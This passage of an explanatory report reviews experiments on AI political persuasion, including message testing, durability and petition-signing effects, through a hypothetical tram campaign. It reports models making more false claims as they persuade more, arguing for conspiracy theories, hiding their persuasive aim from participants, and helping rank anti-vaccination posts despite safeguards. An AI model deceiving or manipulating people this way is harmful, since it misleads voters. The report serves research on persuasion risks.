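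The researchers randomised instructions, which change tone and structure as well as the number of claims. The later contest with canvassers and debaters came closer to testing the effect of the number of claims directly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human message length and reply speed, the number of claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and the persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood.

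The loss is 0.17 points per missing claim, about half the earlier figure, which suggests that each extra claim adds less when a conversation already contains many. However, a length limit also removes explanations and examples, so even this experiment does not isolate the effect of the claims.

### Whether the falsehoods persuade

In the 19-model study, most changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. Across all models, 81% of claims scored above 50 for accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use information and 78% under other instructions. That version's claims were also accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than those of the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Imitation training raised it by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

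The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal details moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

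These figures alone cannot show whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. The falsehoods would then be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive.

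The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to fabricate information, which did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a change to show much about the effect of lying.

Participants in the contest with human persuaders were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. If people cannot tell them apart, a false claim may be as persuasive as a true one, but no more so.

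Falsehoods matter more to persuasion when the position itself is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With no requirement to be accurate, the model raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. In a separate experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6.

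With the accuracy instruction, the share of plainly false claims in the arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, while the average number of relevant claims per conversation hardly changed. The number of claims alone therefore cannot explain how the model promoted conspiracy theories, although the instruction may also have made it concede more. A campaign with a reasonable case for its tram would probably lose little by requiring accuracy, but one that relied on invented figures could lose most of the model's benefit.

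People also do not automatically favour the truth when a model argues against it. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders were more successful with true claims than with false ones, but language models showed no significant difference. Across the paper's experiments, models had relatively less success with falsehoods when the listener was already confident of the truth. Voters are therefore least protected on unfamiliar subjects, such as a new ballot measure.

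### The same instruction in different models

More information does not always make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues compared seven models using the 19-model study's wording of the information instruction, and the instruction did not help all of them.

| Model | Tested | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
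| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

*Effects on the yes/no measure in percentage points, with immigration and the minimum wage combined.*

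The researchers conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence for harm to GPT is much stronger. In August, the standard error of each difference was about 1.6 points, so only GPT-4.1's result clearly differs from zero. Claude and Grok gained in both experiments, but the gains in either one could be due to chance. The gains are also consistent with the 2.3-point benefit in the 19-model study, though that study used a different scale.

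GPT's response to the instruction is surprising because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had gained more from it than most models, so the effect changed direction between models from the same company. The studies also differed in their participants and issues. One covered 707 positions in Britain, and the other two issues in the United States.

One possible reason is that newer models already supply plenty of facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 checkable claims per message from a newer model, compared with 0.70 in the 19-model study, using the same persuasion instructions on some of the same issues. If each extra claim adds less than the one before, asking such a model for more information may help little. It could even displace a tactic that works better. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 unusually often used calls to action, the tactic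 most closely associated with opinion change.

Chen and colleagues also found almost no association between how much a conversation used explicit sources, evidence and numbers and how much opinions changed. This measure differs from a count of claims, because a message can state many facts without citing a source. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that making more claims generally makes AI more persuasive. The best strategy may also depend on the goal. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies and found that information was the least effective at getting people to sign a petition. A campaign that changes its model or its goal therefore needs to test its instructions again.

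### Who gets the uplift

With reward modelling, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If anyone can tune a small open model to match a large commercial one, having the best model gives a campaign little lasting advantage. Such tuning could matter most to groups that commercial developers refuse to serve, since they can run an open model without the developer's safeguards.

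But the small model relied on a reward model to choose its replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can persuade well with a large model's help, but leaves open whether a group with neither a large model nor that much data could do the same. The tuned model's 9 points were also below the 11.8 of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which had no special persuasion training.

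Newer models also seem to persuade more without such training. In the contest with human persuaders, models from 2024 to 2026 given the information instruction moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 for that instruction in the 19-model study. Part of the increase may have come from other differences between the studies, since the later conversations lasted about 14 minutes instead of nine and the debaters had chosen positions they expected to argue well. Still, the result fits the finding that newer models beat campaign videos that older ones had only matched.

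For the tram campaign, the cheapest way to improve persuasion is to test a few sets of instructions on a current commercial model. Reward modelling would probably add less than a point to such a model, and a detailed voter file would probably add even less. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both campaigns use the best models, power could shift to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

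## Testing whether AI improves the messages campaigns use

Most of what a campaign sends to voters is one-way communication. The tram campaign's staff write text messages, canvassing scripts and advertisements, and the manager may only want to know whether using a model improves them. Experiments with chatbots cannot settle this, because a written message cannot respond to a voter's objections, and because staff can edit or discard the model's drafts.

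### A trial of campaign staff

The direct test is to randomly assign campaign writers to work with or without AI. Suppose researchers recruit 60 writers and give each two hours to write a 150-word message in favour of the tram. Half may use a current frontier model. The other half may search the web and use their ordinary software, but no AI. Each writer submits one final message, because deciding what to send is part of the job. The researchers then show the messages to voters at random and ask for their opinion of the tram before and after reading. The uplift is how much more the AI group's messages change voters' opinions than the other group's do. A third set of messages, written by the model and left unedited, would show whether the writers add anything to the model's work.

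Such a trial needs many writers as well as many voters, since one gifted writer could account for the whole difference between two small groups of writers. Suppose the true effects of the messages within each group vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 30 writers per group, chance differences between writers give a standard error of √(2/30), or 0.26 points, however many voters take part. If 10,000 voters per group answer a yes-or-no question, chance differences between voters add a standard error of about 0.69 points. These errors are independent, so the combined standard error is 0.74 points (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the trial would reliably detect only gains of at least 2.1 points. If the voters' first answers explained three-quarters of the variation in their second answers, the smallest detectable gain would fall to 1.2 points.

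*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average campaign advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points in surveys, depending on the election. A trial of 60 writers and 20,000 voters could miss an improvement half as large as a typical advertisement's effect.

No published trial appears to have taken this form. The closest evidence on skilled persuaders comes from the elite debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached with an AI tool. The debaters improved by one point, which could have been chance. After coaching, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. They still made fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the models, so they had copied only a little of what the AI did. The study compared the same debaters before and after coaching, with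 no randomly chosen group that went without it. The debaters also could not use the model while they wrote, whereas campaign staff would.

### Messages from models and from people

More experiments have compared messages that a model wrote alone with messages that people wrote alone. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments on written messages in November and December 2022, with 4,829 Americans, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). Two of the three compared the model's messages with people's and also tested a simple form of teamwork, in which a person read five drafts from the model and picked one.

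| Issue | Model's message | Person's message | Model's draft, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |

*Effects compared with a neutral text, in points on a 0–100 scale of support. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.*

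The model and the human writers were about equally persuasive. Distrust of AI can hardly have affected the comparison, because about 94% of the people who read a model's message about assault weapons thought a human had written it. But the human writers were ordinary survey participants, so the experiments show only that late-2022 models could match amateurs. When Bai and colleagues pooled the two experiments, the drafts that a person had picked beat the model's other drafts by 0.94 points (−0.01 to 1.88), just short of statistical significance. The picked drafts did not clearly beat the messages that people had written themselves.

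*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run in April and May 2024, on whether bigger models write more persuasive messages. The 25,982 American participants either read a message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues or saw no message. Human researchers or one of 24 models wrote each message. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the researchers' messages. Messages from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the experiment, were not significantly more persuasive than those from Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

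The smallest models did badly mainly because some of their messages were incoherent, strayed from the issue or argued for the wrong side. Once a model reliably wrote a clear message on the right subject, extra size added little. The curve that best fitted the data implies that a model ten times larger than the largest in the experiment would gain less than one point. This forecast covers only the effect of size. In conversation, changes in post-training produced large gains between versions of the same model, and they could do the same for written messages.

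Campaigns that already employ good writers have little published evidence on whether a current model would write better messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals, at several levels of personalisation, but asking for a donation is a different task from changing a political opinion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models were more persuasive in some studies and people in others, often because the studies used different model versions, formats and measures.

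### Tailoring a message to its reader

A model could also write a different message for every voter, which no human staff could do. Campaigns call this microtargeting when they base each message on what they know about the recipient. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested microtargeting with GPT-4 on four issues. Some participants read a message the model had tailored to details such as their age and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong details, or the best general message the model could write.

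The general messages moved opinions by 6.20 points on average and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions on China and support for NATO, the general message was significantly better. Giving the model more details about the reader made no reliable difference, adding 0.13 points per detail. Messages tailored to the wrong details moved opinions by only 3.12 points, about half as much as the general ones. One possible reason is that a model told to tailor its message uses some of its 200 words to appeal to the reader's identity, which leaves fewer for the argument.

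The experiment tested one model and one way of instructing it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that the result does not rule out gains from personalisation. Later results are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements matched to the reader's personality were more persuasive, even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than age or party, but a campaign's voter file is much less likely to contain it.

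Tailoring also makes messages harder to test. If the tram campaign writes separate messages for ten kinds of voter, it needs about ten times as many survey participants to learn which messages work, because each kind of voter needs its own test. Personal details also added little in conversation.

### Why choosing can matter more than writing

The scaling experiment also found that effects varied more between messages than between models, so which message a campaign sends matters more than which model wrote it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, after accounting for the issue and the size of the model, the true effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points, compared with 0.98 points for differences between models. Some of the variation between messages probably came from the incoherent ones, which no campaign would send, so the spread among usable drafts is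 likely to be smaller.

Suppose the tram campaign has ten usable drafts whose true effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the ten will be 1.54 points more persuasive than the average draft. With 100 drafts, the gap will average 2.51 points.

The campaign gets this gain only if it can tell which draft is best. Suppose it scores each draft using a predictor, such as the manager's judgement, a survey or another model. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, a draft that scores one standard deviation above average has a true effect that is, on average, half a standard deviation above average. Sending the highest-scoring draft therefore captures, on average, half of the possible gain. In general, the expected gain is the correlation, times the standard deviation of the true effects, times the average number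 of standard deviations by which the best draft exceeds the mean.

| Number of drafts | Perfect choice | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

*Expected gain over sending a random draft, in percentage points, if true effects have a standard deviation of one point.*

A campaign with ten drafts and a fairly good predictor does better than one with 100 drafts and a poor predictor. Going from ten drafts to 100 raises the gain by 63%, while doubling the correlation doubles it. The gain also shrinks if the drafts resemble each other. If a model's 100 drafts varied only half as much as ten drafts from different people, choosing among them with a correlation of 0.5 would gain 0.63 points, compared with 0.77 for the ten human drafts. This is plausible, since the 19-model study suggested that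 commercial models write rather uniform replies.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well people chose in the 2022 experiments. The best of five drafts is 1.16 standard deviations above the average. If the drafts had varied as widely as the messages in the scaling experiment, a perfect choice would have gained about 4.0 points. People's actual choices gained 0.94 points, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.24. That gain is so uncertain that the true correlation could easily be near zero or twice as high.

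### Predicting which message works

Professional experience does not seem to make people better at picking persuasive messages. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public and people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effectiveness of 172 messages about 21 political issues. The professionals did no better than the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. If the tram manager's judgement is equally poor, a model that supplies 100 drafts instead of ten will hardly improve what the campaign sends, because the manager cannot tell which drafts are good.

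General rules about persuasion are not much help either. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 617 advertisements that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaign organisations had tested in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that runs survey experiments for campaigns. More than 500,000 people took part. Research assistants coded the advertisements for features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts. Features that predicted success in one set of elections usually did not predict it in another. The only consistent result was that "pushier" advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in 2020, and this did not hold for vote choice.

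Yet the advertisements did differ in effectiveness. After removing the variation due to chance, the researchers estimated that effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of 1.4 points in the 2018 elections, 0.5 in the 2020 races below the presidency and 0.3 in the 2020 presidential race. On average, the standard deviation was about half the mean effect, so an advertisement 50% better than the typical one is not unusual. The value of choosing among drafts therefore depends on the contest. With ten drafts and a correlation of 0.5, a campaign would gain about 1.1 points in an election like those of 2018, but only about 0.3 in one like the 2020 presidential race.

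Hewitt and colleagues then simulated what a US Senate campaign would gain from testing its advertisements before buying airtime. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make, that each survey participant costs $2.50, and that untested advertising wins one vote for every $200. In the simulation, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would win without it, and 15,197 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would win. The best strategy was to spend roughly 10% to 13% of the media budget on experiments. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford better tests and then show the winning advertisement to more people.

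These simulations assume that an advertisement which does 50% better in a survey also does 50% better on air, an assumption nobody has properly tested. Four of the study's researchers had a financial interest in Swayable. However, the academic researchers analysed the company's complete archive, so the campaigns could not have hidden disappointing results.

Drafting a text message with a language model costs almost nothing, compared with $15,000 for a filmed advertisement, so testing becomes the main expense. In the tram example, a survey needs about 800 voters per draft for its results to have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, if voters answer a yes-or-no question once. At $2.50 per voter, testing ten drafts costs $20,000 and testing 100 costs $200,000. Also asking voters their opinion beforehand could cut these costs by three-quarters, but a local campaign still could not afford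 to test every draft a model can write in an afternoon.

### Using a model to choose

A model might help choose messages by predicting their effects. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer each survey as many different kinds of Americans would, then predicted the effects by comparing its answers across conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

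A campaign should not use 0.85 in the formula for choosing drafts, because the archive covered many different subjects and treatments, and large differences are easier to predict than small ones. Suppose GPT-4's predictions equal the truth plus random error, and the error is the same size for a campaign's drafts. If the standard deviation of those drafts' true effects is only a quarter of that in the archive, the correlation falls from 0.85 to about 0.37. That would still be useful, and probably better than a professional's guess, but only a test on real political drafts could show the actual correlation.

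The economist Steve Bickley, discussing the version of the study published in *Nature*, notes that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions can still be used to rank drafts, but a manager who took them literally would overestimate the winning message's effect and might spend too much on sending it. Combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

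The tram campaign could also have a model score 100 drafts, then test only the ten highest-scoring ones on voters. If the model's correlation is 0.37 and each draft is still tested on 800 voters, the expected gain is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.77 from testing ten unscreened drafts, for the same $20,000. Screening drafts may be the most useful thing a model can do for a campaign's messages, even if it writes no better than the staff. A developer's safeguards may also be less effective at preventing a model from screening messages than from writing them. According to Bickley, the researchers found that a model which might refuse to write anti-vaccination posts could still help identify which existing posts would most discourage vaccination.

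Replacing voters entirely with simulated ones is riskier. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues compared real people talking with GPT-5 to models playing the listener. An ordinary model's belief changes scored 65 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's, though another model assigned the scores. The choice of simulated listener also changed which persuader ranked best. A campaign that tested its drafts only on simulated voters could choose the message that works best on the simulator rather than on real voters.

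### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns began using AI without waiting for a trial. By May 2026, consultants were using it to write speech drafts and social media statements and to research opponents (Deseret News, 2026). Some campaigns used it to produce whole websites and mail pieces. In the Texas Senate primary, Ken Paxton's campaign paid for a fabricated video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, and Cornyn's campaign later replied with a fully AI-generated video. These uses could save money and time without making the messages more persuasive.

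Campaigns have more recently begun using AI to hold text conversations with voters. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when a voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Convos, one of the companies selling the service, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. In late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were using such systems, which can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some campaigns used them to record what voters cared about, and others to change voters' minds. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic House candidate in West Virginia, used one. Parsi described himself as personally "pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that the campaign was listening.

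The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used Convos to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters, and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the chatbot helped. Even if it persuaded one in ten of the people who replied, that would be about 1,000 of the 1.1 million voters texted.

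Another company, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond to its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those people go on to exchange ten or more texts. It also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one per 100. That is lower than the response rate, but both could be accurate if the company texts the same people several times or does not count every reply as a conversation. These figures measure how much contact the system produced, not whether its replies were better than a volunteer's.

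Convos's chief executive describes the product as a volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language. A campaign that could not answer 10,000 voters by hand benefits from this even if each reply is only as good as a volunteer's. But a competitor interviewed by NPR warned that voters could lead a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, so results from experiments that did not identify the AI may not apply there.

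Producing more drafts can improve a campaign's messages only if the campaign chooses among them. Suppose a member of the tram campaign's staff can write three drafts in a day alone and 30 with a model, with the same average quality either way. If the campaign always sends the first draft, using the model saves time but wins no extra voters. If it instead picks a draft using a predictor with a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain rises from 0.42 points with three drafts to 1.02 with 30.

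## Checking whether changed opinions last and lead to action

The tram campaign may talk to a voter in September and need that person's vote in November. A survey taken minutes after the conversation measures the voter's opinion while the arguments are fresh and before anyone has answered them. Some participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. By polling day the voter may have forgotten the argument, heard the other side or decided to stay at home. When Costello and colleagues had a model argue for conspiracy theories, a later correction reversed the rise in belief. The tram's opponents will also try to change the minds of voters the chatbot has persuaded.

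### Running a follow-up survey

To find out how much of the change lasts, the campaign should ask the same question again after an interval fixed in advance, ideally as long as the time between its conversations and the vote. It must also invite the control group to answer, because news and advertising can change everyone's opinion in the meantime. The invitation should not mention the chatbot, because that would remind the people who talked to it of their conversation.

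A follow-up needs more people than the original survey. An effect that shrinks to a third of its size takes nine times as many participants to detect, so if 125 people per group were enough for the immediate effect, the follow-up needs about 1,100. If a quarter of participants don't return, the campaign has to start with nearly 1,500 per group.

People who do not return for the follow-up survey can also bias the result. Suppose 1,000 people talk with the tram chatbot and 1,000 have a neutral chat. A month later, true support is 43% in the chatbot group and 40% in the control group, an effect of 3 points. In the control group, 75% of people return, whatever their view. In the chatbot group, 80% of the tram's supporters return but only 70% of everyone else, because some people resented the lobbying and ignore the invitation. The follow-up survey then counts 344 supporters among 743 people,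 or 46%, and the campaign reports an effect of 6 points, twice the true one. Comparing the overall return rates would not reveal the bias, because they are almost the same, at 74% and 75%.

Researchers can catch some of this bias by checking whether the returning members of each group held similar opinions at the start, but this check misses bias that depends on how people reacted to the conversation. They can also calculate the worst cases by assuming that all the missing people in one group support the tram and none in the other do, and then the reverse. The true effect could then lie anywhere from −21 to +30 points, a range too wide to be useful. With 3% missing from each group, the range would extend only about 3 points either side of the estimate. Paying people well to come back is therefore worthwhile, as is offering a much larger sum to a random sample of those who don't, to learn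 how they differ.

The 19-model study lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of its participants before their immediate second rating, and there were some signs that the losses differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues used people's original ratings in place of the missing ones, and the main results held. This method assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind. It makes little difference when few people are missing, but it could hide much of a real effect after a month in which a quarter of participants dropped out.

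### How much of the effect remains

The large studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025 both contacted participants again. In the *Science* study, which tested 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up one month after participants' conversations with GPT-4o. In one set of conversations 36% of the immediate effect remained, and in another 42%. At those rates, an effect of nine points, about what GPT-4o achieved in that experiment, would have fallen to between three and four points.

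In the *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues found that about 34% of the effect on preferences in the US presidential election remained after roughly 41 days, or about one point of the original 2.9-point gap. This estimate is probably imprecise. If the follow-up was as precise as the first survey, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 1.8 points, so the share remaining could be anything from 5% to more than 60%.

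A single follow-up also cannot show how the effect fades. If it halves at regular intervals, 34% remaining after 41 days implies a half-life of about 26 days, and 12% would remain after 82 days. But if most of the loss comes in the first week and the rest is stable, a third might remain after 82 days. The tram campaign needs to know which is true to decide whether to start its conversations in September or save its money for the last fortnight. It could find out by surveying a different random subset of each group after one week, one month and three months.

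Some changes of belief seem to last better. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They gave these reasons to a version of GPT-4 and told it to argue each person out of the belief, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. According to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the study involved 2,190 people, and belief fell by 20% on average, a reduction that lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) reanalysed one of the study's two experiments and found that belief immediately fell 17.0 points more among the 440 people who discussed their theory than among the 313 in the control group. A later experiment also found a lasting reduction, according to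 *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* from ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

It is not clear why these effects lasted when the political ones faded. People may retain a specific factual rebuttal more easily than a preference for a candidate. Another possible reason is that rival campaigns work hard to win voters back, while few people try to restore a stranger's belief in a conspiracy. The election and policy results are more relevant to the tram campaign.

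### Measuring signatures and donations

A change of opinion that lasts until polling day helps a campaign only if the voter acts on it. The largest test of whether models can get people to act is a pair of petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. The September 2025 experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the March 2026 experiment used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

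The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. In the persuasion group, a model tried to get the participant to sign the petition, and was instructed not to reveal this aim. These conversations lasted about seven minutes. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

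Participants who said they were willing to sign could open the petition's web page, where they had to enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The details went to the petition site and the researchers kept no copy, so a few signatures could have false names, but a completed signature is much stronger evidence than a stated intention.

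| Outcome | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | |
| Clicks in a task that raised money | +2.3 clicks | |

*Effects compared with a neutral conversation. The charity choice differed between the two experiments.*

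The effects on money were small in absolute terms. Participants gave away about £0.08 more of a bonus worth between £0.50 and £4. In the clicking task, each click raised £0.03 for the organisation, up to 100 clicks, so 2.3 extra clicks were worth about £0.07. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty. The September effect was much larger when participants could redirect money that the researchers were going to donate anyway, at no cost to themselves.

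The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points does not show that newer models mobilise people better, because the researchers also changed the instructions and some of the petitions. The instruction to give facts about the issue appeared in both experiments, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16. Better instructions therefore cannot explain the whole increase, but the new petitions or participants might explain the rest.

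Neither experiment included a human persuader, so they show an effect compared with no persuasion, not compared with a canvasser. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with human persuaders on donations. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, they report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraising canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

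Measuring actions can also reveal differences that measuring opinions misses. When GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised and lowered belief in conspiracy theories by similar amounts. But when Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts, GPT-4o's arguments against the theories had a large effect on what they wrote, while its arguments for them had little.

### Whether opinion change predicts action

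In the March experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each.

| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a firm pledge in small steps | 20.6 |
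| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on impact | Show how individual actions produce results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Information on the issue | Give facts and evidence about the cause | 16.2 |

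*Percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. The four strategies with a range all fell within it.*

The strategies differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.002), but the standard error of the difference between any two was up to 2.2 points, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The information strategy ranked last for getting people to sign the petition, although it was among the best at changing opinions. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies raised signing without a statistically significant effect on support.

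The conditions that moved support most did not reliably produce the most signatures. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across September's 15 conditions, which combined five models with three kinds of persuasive instruction, and 0.18 across March's eight strategies. The researchers conclude that earlier findings about AI persuasion, nearly all based on attitudes, may generalise poorly to behaviour.

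The correlations alone are weak evidence for this because the samples are very small, with 15 in September and eight in March. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for September and −0.60 to 0.79 for March. Combining the two narrows the interval only to about −0.37 to 0.51, which still includes positive correlations large enough to be useful.

Chance variation within each condition also pulls the correlations towards zero. The 15 conditions had about 430 people each, so the standard error of each signing rate was up to 2.4 points. If the true effects on signing had a standard deviation of two points, roughly the spread among the March strategies, even a perfect link between opinion and action would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.65. A test with conditions that differed more, such as one very good and one very poor at getting people to act,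 would be more likely to detect a link.

The comparison between instructions is more convincing because it rests on thousands of people rather than a few conditions. In September, information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion instructions. Yet signing rose by about 12 points with information and 13 with the random instructions. Roughly 2,100 people received each, so the margin of error on that one-point difference is about 3 points. If signing had risen in proportion to support, information would have produced nearly three times as many extra signatures. The March result is similar, with 16 points for information and an average of 20 for the other strategies.

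So a large gain in opinion change can bring no detectable gain in action, at least when the gain comes from adding information. It is less certain whether this also holds for differences between models. These results compare averages across conditions rather than following individuals, so they don't rule out that changing someone's mind affects whether that person signs. They also cover only actions that people took within minutes, so they don't show whether the urge to act outlasts the conversation.

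### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

One explanation is that opinions and actions changed in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared participants who already supported their petition (those scoring above 5 on a seven-point scale) with everyone else. Opinions changed mainly among the unconvinced, while signing increased mainly among existing supporters. Supporters had less room to rise on the opinion scale, but a further check suggested that this did not explain the pattern. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. A supporter who has never got round to signing may well respond to a plan for when and how to sign, but doesn't need more facts about nuclear weapons.

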